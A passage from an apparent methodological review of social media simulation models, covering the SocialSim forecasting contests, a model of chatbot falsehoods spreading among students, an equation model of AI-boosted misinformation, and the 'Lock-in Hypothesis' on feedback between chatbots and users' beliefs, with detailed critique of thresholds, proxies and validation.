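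All models except link prediction scored similarly on popularity, though replay did best for repositories. About 30% of the list of the 500 most popular repositories changes every month, which limits how accurate any forecast based on past activity can be. The popularity measure leaves out users and repositories that first appeared during the test, which are the hardest to forecast.

Blythe and colleagues conclude that the three models with constant individual probabilities were the most successful overall. They attribute this to the models describing each user separately and to GitHub users changing their habits slowly. Their conclusion is reasonable for issue reports, but not for daily contributors, where these models came last. The differences among the three are also too small to interpret after a single test month.

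### Results for all three platforms

Murić and colleagues report that their approach performed best of all the entries across a broad range of measures. In their base model, agents decide according to past frequencies, much as in the GitHub baseline. The other versions add learned decisions, bursts copied from the training data, or both. The first two rows below are similarity scores based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (higher is better), and the rest are errors (lower is better).

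| Measure | Shuffled replay | Base | Learned decisions | Bursts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of shares across platforms (similarity) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Timing of audience sizes across platforms (similarity) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Correlation of shares between platforms (error) | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Speed of spread (error) | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
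| Number of bursts (error) | 35.7 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 41.7 |
| New users per burst (error) | 66.7 | 111.1 | 111.1 | 142.9 | 83.3 |
| Duration of bursts (error) | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All versions beat replay by a wide margin on timing, but this replay is a much weaker baseline than the one in the GitHub study because Murić and colleagues shuffled the order of the old events, which destroys most of the information about timing. The base model is a more informative comparison. The version with both additions beat it on 11 of 14 measures of spread across platforms and nearly halved the error in the correlation of shares. On bursts, it did better in only two of five comparisons, and its error in the number of bursts was more than twice as large. Shuffled replay had the lowest error of all for the duration of bursts and the number of new users in them. Past bursts are evidently of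 little use for predicting when the next ones will come, and Murić and colleagues conclude that bursts are hard to predict without outside signals.

The UCF team based its models on social theory. In one, attention goes to active users and recent content, then fades. In another, users pass on information with probabilities that depend on who has influenced them before. Garibay and colleagues also combined these models with a replay of past activity. The numbers below are for the second model, with errors rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

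| Measure | Theory alone | Theory with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Which users are most active | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Which users are most popular | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Distribution of events over days | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Distribution of links among users | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Average shortest path in the network | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Overall features of the network were easy to reproduce, but the leading users were hard to identify even with replay. The results do not seem to support the view that models which explain more also perform better, although Garibay and colleagues think they do. In the combined version, replay supplied about 90% of the interactions and improved most of the user-level scores. Their detailed comparison also does not include replay alone, so it cannot show whether the theory added anything.

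### When replaying the past works

In *Modeling information diffusion in social media*, replay took little compute and often forecast the near future reliably, but it could fail badly when the volume of discussion changed. Its forecasts of total activity had an average error of 399% for Twitter discussions of the 2019 political crisis in Venezuela and 825% for a dataset on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, an infrastructure programme. The best of the team's own models reduced these errors to 90% and 76%. On YouTube, however, replay had the lowest error for Venezuela, 52%.

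The percentages make the team's models look better than they are. A forecast of no posts has an error of 100%, so an error of 90% for Venezuelan Twitter is only slightly better. Models that used news and databases of political events predicted sudden peaks better, at least when that information was recent. With three days of it, they could generally follow the next day's ups and downs, but their forecasts 21 days ahead were almost flat.

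Groups were also easier to forecast than individuals. In one dataset, the team's models improved on replay by 36–46% for the volume of activity but by only 15–30% for the network of who interacts with whom. On some topics, at least 60% of the Twitter users and 90% of the YouTube users who took part each day had not appeared in the training data. Agents built from individual histories cannot represent these users.

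### What a good forecast proves

The ground-event model scored well with a clearly wrong mechanism. GitHub users rarely watch the same repository twice, but in the basic version of this model, every simulated watch repeats one the same user has already made. The model still ranked popular repositories about as well as the competing models did, presumably because a project that attracted many watchers in January tends to attract many in February.

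Such a forecast also provides no evidence about influence. If a modeller deletes the most popular developer from the baseline simulation, all the other agents carry on as before, including those that work on the developer's repositories. The preferential attachment model lets users follow one another and did not forecast popularity any better, but this is only weak evidence that influence is unimportant on GitHub. If a programmer joined a project because a colleague had done so, the programmer's history contains the project but not the reason. Past influence can therefore improve the forecasts of a model that merely continues this history, even though the model doesn't represent influence.

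A useful explanation can also produce a bad forecast because another part of the model fails. *Modeling information diffusion in social media* describes a simulation that first predicted how many messages people would post, then used a second component to predict who would reply to whom. The team compared the simulated and real distributions of replies per user for eight topics. The simulation beat replay on only two topics when it used its own forecasts of volume, but on six when the team supplied the real volume. Most of the failure therefore came from the volume forecast, and a modeller who looked only at the final score would have blamed the wrong component.

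Modellers can test explanations more fairly by supplying the real outside events, such as the time of an election result or the release of a security patch, and checking whether the agents respond as people did. This would remove one common reason for failure, although success would not rule out rival mechanisms.

DARPA wanted more than forecasts, and Garibay and colleagues list explainability and "experimental power" among the contest's criteria, along with accuracy and the ability to generalise. The scores these teams published almost entirely measure accuracy. None measures whether a simulation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention, such as removing a group of accounts, which someone planning a response to a disinformation campaign would need to know.

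### When the platform changes

Users' habits change even when the platform stays the same. Blythe and colleagues found that the previous month's list of the 200 most active users contained about 75% of the next month's top 200, while a list based on the previous seven months contained only 56%. Most of their agents made better forecasts with one month of data than with the full record.

A sudden change, such as a new ranking algorithm, is harder to handle. Suppose a platform starts to recommend posts from strangers. Replay continues the old pattern and misses the effect, but it needs only two weeks of new records to recover. An agent with constant probabilities adapts more slowly if its history still includes the period before the change. A statistical model of users' decisions may fail in a less obvious way. If users retweeted their friends mainly because the old feed showed them little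 else, the model has learned a preference for friends that partly reflects that feed.

An explanatory model can in principle forecast the effect of a platform change before it happens, provided the model represents what is being changed. In the USC simulator, a modeller could change the rule for which posts an agent can see without changing how the agent responds to them. That would work only if people respond to strangers' posts as agents do in the model, and records from the old platform contain few such cases. A small randomised trial of the new feed could supply them. The modeller could then fit the agents' responses to one part of the trial and forecast the behaviour of users in another, which would test the model on the change itself.

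## A model of false statements by chatbots spreading through a network

*Quantifying the uncertainty of LLM hallucination spreading in complex adaptive social networks* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simulates how false statements made by chatbots spread through a network. Hao, Wu and colleagues based their agents on education statistics and message logs, and asked a language model how convincing the falsehoods were. Unlike the SocialSim teams, they had no record of what users later did to compare with their results. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, so the study is mainly useful as an example of how inputs can determine a simulation's conclusions.

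### The rules

The main simulation represents 2,000 undergraduates as agents. Each agent has a willingness to share, S, and an ability to recognise falsehoods, called discernment, d, both between 0 and 1. Each agent also belongs to one of six communities, which represent fields of study such as medicine or literature. The false statement belongs to a community too, and has a truthfulness rating, V, which is close to 1 if the statement is very hard to tell from a true one.

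An agent that receives the statement believes it if d ≤ V, and then shares it with probability S. If d > V, the agent recognises the falsehood and does not share it.

Two adjustments of 0.1 come before this comparison. Agents in the statement's own community gain 0.1, because medical students know more about medicine. Agents that hear the statement from a member of their own community lose 0.1, because people tend to trust their own group. Here is how an agent with a discernment of 0.35 responds to a false medical statement with a rating of 0.375:

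| Agent's field | Source of the statement | Adjusted discernment | Believes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none (starting agent) | 0.45 | no |
| Medicine | student of another field | 0.45 | no |
| Medicine | medical student | 0.35 | yes |
| Literature | literature student | 0.25 | yes |
| Literature | student of another field | 0.35 | yes |

The table applies each adjustment once, but the published formula adds the adjustments to the discernment from the previous step, so a medical student could gain another 0.1 at every step and go from 0.35 to 0.75 in four steps. If the program works that way, the length of a step matters a great deal, but Hao and colleagues do not specify it.

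Willingness to share also rises at each step, by the number of agents that have shared the statement divided by the statement's age and by the population size. This amount is never negative, so willingness never falls, although Hao and colleagues write that people lose interest in old news.

The network is scale-free, and each new agent makes a single link, so only one route connects any two agents. An agent that refuses to share therefore cuts off everyone beyond it. With 2,000 agents, the average route has between seven and eight links. If one agent in ten recognised a falsehood and all the others shared it, a statement from a single starting agent would reach only about half of the population on average. Hao and colleagues report that the more convincing falsehoods reached almost everyone. They do not say how many agents had the statement at the start, so a large number of starting agents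 might explain the difference. The program may also have used a denser network than the one described in the paper.

### Why one falsehood spread and another did not

Hao and colleagues first simulated the spread of false summaries from four versions of GPT-3.5. Those from the oldest version had a rating of 0.375 and did not spread. The team then compared three kinds of output from the newest version: answers to questions, summaries and dialogue. The false dialogue had a rating of 0.425 and spread slowly. This looks like a threshold for how convincing a chatbot's falsehoods must be before they spread.

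The published settings suggest a simpler explanation. Hao and colleagues set the discernment of the "vast majority" of agents above 0.3. The starting agents gain 0.1 because they always belong to the statement's community, and they lose nothing because they do not hear the statement from anyone. Most of them therefore have a discernment above 0.4. A statement rated 0.375 cannot deceive these agents, but one rated 0.425 can deceive those with the least discernment.

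Hao and colleagues also attribute the failure at 0.375 to the starting agents' extra discernment. The threshold of 0.4 is an inference, because they do not give the exact distribution for students or test any ratings between 0.375 and 0.425. If 0.3 is treated as a strict minimum, small changes to the starting attributes move the threshold past one or both of the ratings:

| Starting attributes | Rating needed | 0.375 | 0.425 |
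|---|---|---|---|
| As published: minimum 0.30, gain of 0.10 | 0.40 | stops | can spread |
| Minimum of 0.20 | 0.30 | can spread | can spread |
| Minimum of 0.35 | 0.45 | stops | stops |
| Starting agents from another community, no gain | 0.30 | can spread | can spread |
| Gain of 0.14 | 0.44 | stops | stops |

The last row is a realistic alternative. Hao and colleagues describe the gain of 0.1 as one level of education, but they use seven levels, and seven equal steps between 0 and 1 would each be about 0.14.

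The threshold also applies only to the starting agents. A statement rated 0.375 can deceive a literature student with a discernment of 0.35, as the first table shows, so the same medical falsehood might have spread if a literature student had received it first.

The threshold largely disappears in a more varied population. For the United States as a whole, Hao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution of discernment with a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.18, cut off at 0 and 1. About 15% of starting agents from that population would believe the statement rated 0.375, and about 22% would believe the one rated 0.425. With ten starting agents, at least one would believe the statement in 79% of runs at the lower rating and 92% at the higher one.

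### Where the numbers come from

Each of the three main inputs is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for one that nobody measured.

| Input | What it should represent | What the data measure |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment d | ability to recognise a chatbot's falsehoods | level of education in the United States, 2019 |
| Truthfulness V | how convincing a falsehood is to people | how often GPT-3.5 fails to recognise it |
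| Willingness S | tendency to pass on a statement | number of people a student sent private messages to |

The education data are sound, but education may be a poor proxy for discernment. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) found no credible effect of education on people's ability to tell true news from false.

Hao and colleagues based their truthfulness rating on HaluEval, a benchmark for false statements by language models. They instructed GPT-3.5 to write false answers, summaries and replies, then asked its newest version whether each one was false. The more often it failed to recognise them, the higher the rating. No people judged the statements, and falsehoods written on request may be more or less convincing than the mistakes a chatbot makes by accident.

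The newest version had the most trouble recognising its own falsehoods, and Hao and colleagues conclude that newer versions write more convincing ones. But the same model wrote and judged these statements, so it may just be bad at recognising its own errors. Having another company's model or a group of students judge them could have distinguished between the two explanations.

The ratings are also imprecise. Hao and colleagues made at least 500 requests per test. If a rating is the share of 500 statements that the judge failed to recognise, its 95% margin of error is about 0.04. The statements rated 0.375 and 0.425 are each only 0.025 from the inferred threshold of 0.40, so sampling error alone could have put either one on the other side of it.

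Hao and colleagues take willingness to share from what they call the real Facebook social network, with 1,899 nodes, 59,835 time-stamped ties and 20,296 one-mode ties. These figures exactly match a dataset that the network researcher Tore Opsahl distributes as the "Facebook-like Social Network", which comes from an online community for students at the University of California, Irvine, not from Facebook. In *Thesis*, Opsahl says the messages were sent between April and October 2004 and that their content was not available. In SNAP's *CollegeMsg temporal network*, Stanford University's version of the data, each link is a private message. The dataset therefore shows who wrote to whom, but not whether anyone passed on a claim.

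Hao and colleagues derived willingness from each student's out-degree centrality, which is based on the number of people the student wrote to. Their fitted curve for how common each value x is,

y = 0.7614 x^(−0.7617) − 7.2551,

falls to zero at about x = 0.05. Used as published, it gives no agent more than a 5% chance of sharing at the start, and the average is about 0.5%. The average student wrote to 10.69 of the 1,898 others, or 0.56%, so x appears to be the fraction of the whole community that a student wrote to. A student with the same contacts in a community ten times as large would seem only a tenth as willing to share.

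With values this low, a falsehood would usually die out close to where it started, unless agents had very many chances to share it. Hao and colleagues report rapid spread, so their program probably rescaled the values or gave agents repeated chances. The main simulation uses the artificial network, although the Irvine data contain a real one with far more links per person.

The rule d ≤ V would be a problem even with good proxies, because it compares a person's education with a language model's error rate as if both were on the same scale. Carpentras and Quayle found that distorting an opinion scale can change a model's result, and the same applies here. Squaring every discernment value keeps the agents in the same order but lowers the minimum from 0.3 to 0.09 and the threshold from 0.40 to 0.19.

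A modeller could avoid much of this by showing real chatbot errors to a sample of students and recording who believes them and who would pass them on. The share of students who believe each statement would replace both d and V, with no need to convert between scales. The answers about sharing would only be stated intentions, but they would be closer to the behaviour in the model than a count of private messages from 2004.

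### Validation against another model

Hao and colleagues tested their results against the rumour model in Chen and Wang's *Rumor spreading model considering rumor credibility, correlation and crowd classification* (2020). They ran both models on the same type of scale-free network and compared the shapes of the curves. In both, the number of spreaders rose quickly, peaked and fell to zero, while the number of agents that refused to spread the falsehood rose and then levelled off. Hao and colleagues conclude that their model can explain how false information spreads in real social networks.

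The two models' results were almost certain to agree, because in both models the population is fixed and agents that stop spreading do not start again. The number of spreaders therefore has to fall eventually, and the number of agents that have stopped can only grow. A version with randomly chosen discernment values would produce similar curves whenever the falsehood spread at all, so the comparison provides almost no evidence for the parts of the model that are specific to chatbots, such as the truthfulness ratings.

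The curves for refusal also represent different groups. Chen and Wang's "stiflers" include people who spread the rumour earlier and then stopped. Hao and colleagues compared these stiflers with agents that recognised the falsehood and did not share it, but put former spreaders in a separate category.

They chose this rumour model because, they wrote, it had been validated with real data, but that validation was weak. Chen and Wang used Twitter posts from the first six hours of each of two events, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Sydney siege. They tried many parameter values and kept those that produced simulated curves resembling the recorded ones, judging the match by eye. They held back no data for a separate test. The posts were original tweets and replies, so a reply that agreed with a rumour counted as spreading it.

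Chen and Wang also acknowledge that the number of stiflers is hard to determine from these data, and they compared their model with the data only for spreaders and people who hesitated. The stifler curve that Hao and colleagues used as a benchmark had therefore never been tested against a record of real behaviour. Any error in it could pass from one model to the next while both appeared validated.

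### One curve per setting

The paper's title refers to quantifying uncertainty, but Hao and colleagues do not report repeated runs or a range of results for any setting. They vary the version of GPT-3.5 and the kind of task, but not the adjustments of 0.1, the number of communities, the distribution of discernment or the number of links per agent. Their data are available only on request.

Repeated runs matter most close to the threshold. At a rating of 0.425, only starting agents with a discernment of 0.325 or less believe the statement. If 5% of students have a discernment that low, a single starting agent believes the statement in 5% of runs, while at least one of 50 starting agents believes it in 92% of runs. One run is not enough to tell whether slow spread is typical of this rating or happened by chance.

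A basic check would take little computation, because these agents follow simple rules and the language model is needed only for the ratings. Trying every rating from 0.30 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, with 100 seeds each, takes 2,100 runs. Repeating this for several distributions of discernment would show whether the threshold still appears. The methods for separating the effects of attributes, networks and chance are the same as for bounded-confidence models.

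### A range of 5.7% to 37.8% for generative AI

Another model, from 2025, comes with a more quotable result: generative AI increases the number of people who forward misinformation by 5.7% to 37.8%. The model has no individual agents. Differential equations describe how 10,000 users move between five groups:

- susceptible users, who have not yet seen the message or could see it again
- exposed users, who have seen it but not forwarded it
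- users who forward it
- users who continue to forward it after a warning that it has been "forwarded many times"
- users who have stopped

All users are equally likely to meet, and nothing is random, so repeated runs would be identical.

AI activity, M, grows with the number of people who forward the message and fades without them. It moves exposed users into the forwarding group at the rate α₂(t)·M·E, where E is the number of exposed users and

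α₂(t) = a(1 − e^(−kt)).

Here a is the maximum strength of the AI's influence and k is the speed at which the AI adapts. Neither can be negative, so the AI can only push exposed users towards forwarding. The model also has a parameter that lets AI bring the message to new people, but it is zero in the published comparison.

The range comes from six scenarios with different parameter values and is not a margin of error. Each scenario compares the long-run number of people forwarding the message with and without AI. The increases below are recalculated from the published group sizes, and the last column shows the largest increase the equations allow if AI influence is unlimited.

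| Scenario | Forwarding without AI | Forwarding with AI | Increase | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate content | 1.47% | 1.74% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| Close peer networks | 19.67% | 22.18% | 12.8% | 13.0% |
| Emotional content | 56.52% | 59.73% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Content that fits existing beliefs | 3.41% | 3.83% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Trusted source | 29.47% | 31.77% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
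| Early moderation | 2.95% | 3.35% | 13.6% | 14.5% |

Five of the six increases match the published ones. The published increase for accurate content is 37.8%, but the model's group sizes give 19.0% and its equations allow at most 19.6%, so 37.8% is almost certainly a mistake. The range should be 5.7% to 19.0%.

The limit exists because AI can add forwarders in the long run only by shrinking the exposed group. The number of susceptible users is the same with and without AI, and forwarders make up a fixed share of everyone who is neither susceptible nor exposed. In the accurate-content scenario, AI reduces the exposed group from 1,641 users to 54, so even a much stronger AI could add very few more forwarders. The range therefore mostly reflects how many users each scenario leaves in the exposed group without AI, and is a poor measure of how persuasive AI is.

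The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Accurate content has the largest percentage increase, but this amounts to less than 0.3% of all users, compared with 3.2% for emotional content. The effect is much larger at the peak of the spread, when 6,045 people forward the message in the accurate-content scenario with AI, about nine times the 656 who do so without it.

The parameter values come from earlier research on misinformation and from multipliers based on it. For example, the model gives emotional content eight times the infection rate of accurate content. Nobody has yet fitted the model to a record of how a false message spread, though its developers call this a critical next step.

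The model's main sensitivity analysis does not cover AI. For the version without AI and another with fact-checkers, the developers drew 1,000 random sets of parameters per scenario, within 10% and then 20% of the chosen values. The ranking of the scenarios hardly changed. For the AI version, they varied only the parameters a and k. They considered a fuller analysis unnecessary because AI had increased forwarding in every scenario. But the equations already favour an increase, and the uncertainty is in its size. In the accurate-content scenario, halving the rate at which exposed users start to forward, from 0.05 to 0.025, doubles the largest possible increase to 39%.

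The tests of a and k also produced an apparent threshold, with forwarding increasing only once k, the speed of adaptation, exceeded roughly 0.00001. The threshold appears because the simulation stops before an AI that adapts very slowly has had time to do so, and a longer run would lower it. α₂ eventually approaches a for any positive k, so the long-run result does not depend on k.

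## A model of feedback between chatbots and their users' beliefs

In the chatbot models above, AI influences people, but people do not influence the AI. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model influence in both directions in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. (They are not the group that retracted its paper on limited attention.) They propose that chatbots learn beliefs from their users and repeat them, and that users mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. In their account, companies then train the next version on the strengthened beliefs, and eventually the population becomes certain of something false and new evidence hardly changes anyone's mind. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation with generative agents and an analysis of real chatbot conversations.

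### How an echo becomes evidence

In the mathematical model, N agents estimate an unknown number μ. At every step each agent measures it once, with a random error of variance σ². Agent i's private belief is the average of its own measurements, μ̂ᵢ. The precision of that belief, pᵢ, is the number of measurements divided by σ². Each agent also has an aggregate belief ν̂ᵢ, with precision qᵢ, which includes what it hears from others:

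qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + Σ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t)

ν̂ᵢ(t+1) = [pᵢ(t+1) μ̂ᵢ(t+1) + Σ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t) ν̂ⱼ(t)] / qᵢ(t+1)

The sums run over all other agents j, and wᵢⱼ is agent i's trust in agent j. At a trust of 1, agent i accepts j's precision in full. At 0.1 it counts ten of j's measurements as one, and at 0 it ignores j.

With full trust, this is the correct way to combine independent sources. But j's belief may already contain i's measurements. Suppose a person and a chatbot trust each other fully, and the chatbot makes no measurements. The person measures 12, and the chatbot learns this and repeats it. The person now counts two measurements of 12. After another round, the person counts three, and the chatbot learns those as well. If the person's second real measurement is 8, the average should be 10, but the person combines the two real measurements with the chatbot's three at 12 and gets 11.2.

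Qiu and colleagues put all the trust values into a matrix W. Here it is for a chatbot with three users, where each row shows whom that agent trusts:

| | Chatbot | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot learns from each user with strength λ₁, and each user trusts the chatbot with strength λ₂. Users never talk to one another.

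### The threshold for lock-in

Suppose the chatbot's precision includes an amount c that comes from repetition. Each user adds λ₂c to their own precision. The chatbot then takes a fraction λ₁ of that from each of its N − 1 users, so after two steps c has become (N − 1)λ₁λ₂c. Over many steps, this amount shrinks toward zero if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1 and grows without limit if the product is above 1. The square root of this product is the spectral radius of W, the size of its largest eigenvalue.

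| Trust in each direction, N = 101 | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | everyone converges on the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | convergence on the truth, with too much confidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | a confident false consensus |

Above the threshold, early measurements largely determine the result because their weight has had the most time to grow. At 1.21, the equations imply that measurements from the first ten steps end up with about 61% of the total weight, no matter how many follow. After 100 steps, the chatbot's precision corresponds to more than 8 million measurements, although the whole group has made only 10,100.

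A group that crosses the threshold stops learning, but its false consensus may still be very close to the truth. With a trust of 0.11, the typical error of the consensus is about 3% of the error of a single measurement. If people measuring a room are typically off by 10 cm, the group settles about 3 mm from the true length, while the chatbot's precision after 100 steps implies an error of about 0.03 mm. Higher trust makes the error larger because fewer early steps decide the result.

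The good outcome below the threshold also depends on people's errors being independent and averaging out to zero. If everyone has read the same false report, more measurements will not correct the resulting error, whatever the trust values. Qiu and colleagues mention forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from people.

### How to measure trust

With a million users, a trust of about 0.001 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. If trust stays constant as the group grows, lock-in therefore looks almost unavoidable for a popular chatbot. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust probably does not stay constant, since a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. If the chatbot instead gives all its users together a fixed weight C, then λ₁ is C/(N − 1), and the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂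 is Cλ₂, which does not depend on the number of users.

An experiment could measure λ₂. Suppose a person estimates a quantity at 40, a chatbot answers 60 with the same stated certainty, and the person moves to 45. The updating equation gives (40 + 60λ₂)/(1 + λ₂) = 45, so λ₂ is one third. To test for double counting, researchers would also tell some participants that the chatbot had learned from people like them, and see whether they give its answer less weight. The model assumes that users don't know this, and *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) notes that many users take chatbots to be neutral sources.

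A single λ₂ may not describe real users well. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, and in 28.7% they already agreed with it and became more certain. In 22.1% their belief did not change, and in 19.3% they shifted their stance away from the AI's. The model cannot represent this last reaction because its trust values are never negative.

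Outsiders would find λ₁ much harder to measure. A company could train two copies of a chatbot on conversations that differ only in the users' opinions on one question, then compare the copies' answers. The difference would measure the combined influence of all users, which the threshold depends on.

There is some evidence that language models treat repetition as evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models sets of reports and told them which ones only relayed earlier reports. They had already trained both models on the correct probabilities for individual cases. Eight relays without any new evidence still shifted the models' answers by an average of 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 73–75%. Another training method, which also penalised such shifts, reduced them by about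 90%. But this method requires information about where each report came from, which ordinary conversations rarely include.

### A simulation with 100 generative agents

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, for 100 agents and for a single adviser, which they call the authority. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post opinions and invite others to dispute them:

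- whether public discourse, and with it people, has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether people should remember the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she did not step down after her second cancer diagnosis

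In each round, an agent tells the adviser its belief. The adviser, which also sees beliefs from the group, replies with a belief of its own, and the agent updates. Another language model places every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite statements. On all four topics the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and Qiu and colleagues report that this held across eight runs. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and were clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

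In one published exchange, an agent starts out believing that Ginsburg lost her legacy because of her pride. The adviser replies that her decision reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent adopts that view, although neither has mentioned any new fact about her.

The instructions make this kind of result likely. They tell agents that the adviser has expertise, and in the published examples every agent has raised or high trust in it. Agents must take an "unambiguous stance", may not answer that the issue is complex, and must state their belief in fewer than ten words. These rules discourage positions near the middle of the scale. The adviser's only sources of information are the agents' beliefs and its own training, and agents cannot look anything up or talk to one another.

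The agents may also have converged on the language model's own opinion. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a common problem in such simulations, even when each agent is assigned a different persona. Qiu and colleagues do not report a run in which the adviser cannot see the agents' beliefs, which would help to distinguish this explanation from feedback. If the agents still ended near 0.9 in such a run, feedback would not be the cause. All their agents are also language models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only networks lost diversity while networks that included people kept more of it.

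The simulation shows convergence, but lock-in also requires beliefs to resist new evidence, and the agents never received any. The questions also have no agreed true answer, so the runs cannot show convergence on a falsehood.

Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier design that failed, in which simulated users questioned a tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, the whole list ended up on a single topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus in the other. This looked like lock-in, but it disappeared when the team removed the rule that cut the list back to 100 items after each update. They discarded the design and based the next one on their equations. That was reasonable, but it means the final simulation illustrates the mathematical model more than it tests it.

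### The test on real conversations

For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT models. The users got free access to the models through a website in exchange for sharing their conversations. The team removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, since most of these probably came from automated programs.

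They did not measure beliefs. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change", and an algorithm arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters above. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of a set of concepts is

D = 1 − log E[|T| / |T(u,v)|] / log |T|,

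where |T| is the number of concepts in the tree and |T(u,v)| is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both u and v, two concepts drawn at random from the set. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If every pair has only the whole tree in common, D is 1. If every pair falls within a cluster of 100, D is 0.5.

The average inside the logarithm makes D very sensitive to repetition. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are the same concept twice, D is also about 0.5. One popular subject, or a batch of automated requests that got past the filter, could therefore lower D substantially.

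The team used a regression kink design to study the effect of new chatbot versions. This method fits one curve to the data before a version switch and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes on that date. If diversity rises by 0.02 a month before the switch and falls by 0.01 a month after it, the slope has changed by −0.03. Most other influences should change gradually, so a sudden change in slope on the date of a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

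| Test, on value-laden concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trend, GPT-4 | diversity fell |
| Overall trend, GPT-3.5 | diversity rose |
| Slope at one GPT-4 switch | turned downwards |
| Slope at two GPT-3.5 switches | turned downwards both times |
| Effect of switches on individual heavy users | negative, but not significant (p = 0.07) |

All the results except the last are statistically significant. The rise for GPT-3.5 is a problem for the hypothesis, since users of both models should be in the same feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some specialised tasks from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this does not explain the difference on value-laden concepts. On all concepts together, diversity also fell for GPT-3.5, but it rose when the team excluded suspected automated requests.

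The changes in slope are more consistent. But for the later of the two GPT-3.5 switches, four of the six measures of diversity showed no significant change, and the estimate for one of those four was an increase.

The per-user analysis covers the most active 1% of users and controls for each user's identity, language, date and other factors. The effect was negative on all six measures and significant on two (p = 0.030 and 0.035). A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.0083. This correction is probably too strict because the measures overlap, but the evidence is still weak. The result for the main measure is based on 181 users.

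### Other explanations for the fall in diversity

The feedback loop is one of several possible causes of a change at a version switch. People may also use a new version differently because it is better at some tasks and worse at others. The hypothesis requires that the new version was trained on data from people whom earlier versions had influenced. OpenAI listed September 2021 as the end of the training data for all the GPT-3.5 versions in WildChat, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so for these versions the loop could only have worked through later fine-tuning.

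The mix of users and tasks was also changing. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied a later and larger release of WildChat. The share of conversations that asked the chatbot to write text rose from 22.8% to 55.3%, while simple factual queries fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. Such a shift can change which concepts appear in the conversations even if no one's beliefs change. In separate data on about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot, they found that individuals changed their habits very little and that most of the change in the population came from new users who differed from earlier ones. They also warn that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and automated requests, so its users may not represent chatbot users in general.

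Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found that nearly 95% of users in the larger WildChat release had only one conversation, so an overall trend in WildChat is weak evidence of how individuals change. Karnam and colleagues instead collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, with about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. These people discussed increasingly diverse topics with ChatGPT, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports a similar broadening in WildChat. Neither finding refutes the lock-in hypothesis, because people can ask about more topics while their opinions on each become more alike. The same objection applies to the original test, since two users who argue for and against abortion may mention exactly the same concepts.

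### Testing a model through an indirect prediction

The WildChat analysis tests for a symptom the hypothesis predicts, but does not estimate λ₁ or λ₂. Finding the symptom is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely without the proposed cause. Suppose a fall in diversity after a version switch is 90% likely if the loop exists and 60% likely if it does not. Seeing the fall would then raise even odds on the loop to only 3 to 2.

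In the mathematical model, falling diversity cannot show which side of the threshold a population is on, because it occurs on both. Users' beliefs become more alike even at a trust of 0.09, where everyone approaches the truth. The response to new evidence can distinguish the two sides, because a new set of measurements still changes the group's belief below the threshold but has almost no effect far into lock-in. A more direct test would measure people's opinions and certainty, show them good evidence against a belief they share with their chatbot, and check whether long-term users respond less than comparable new users.

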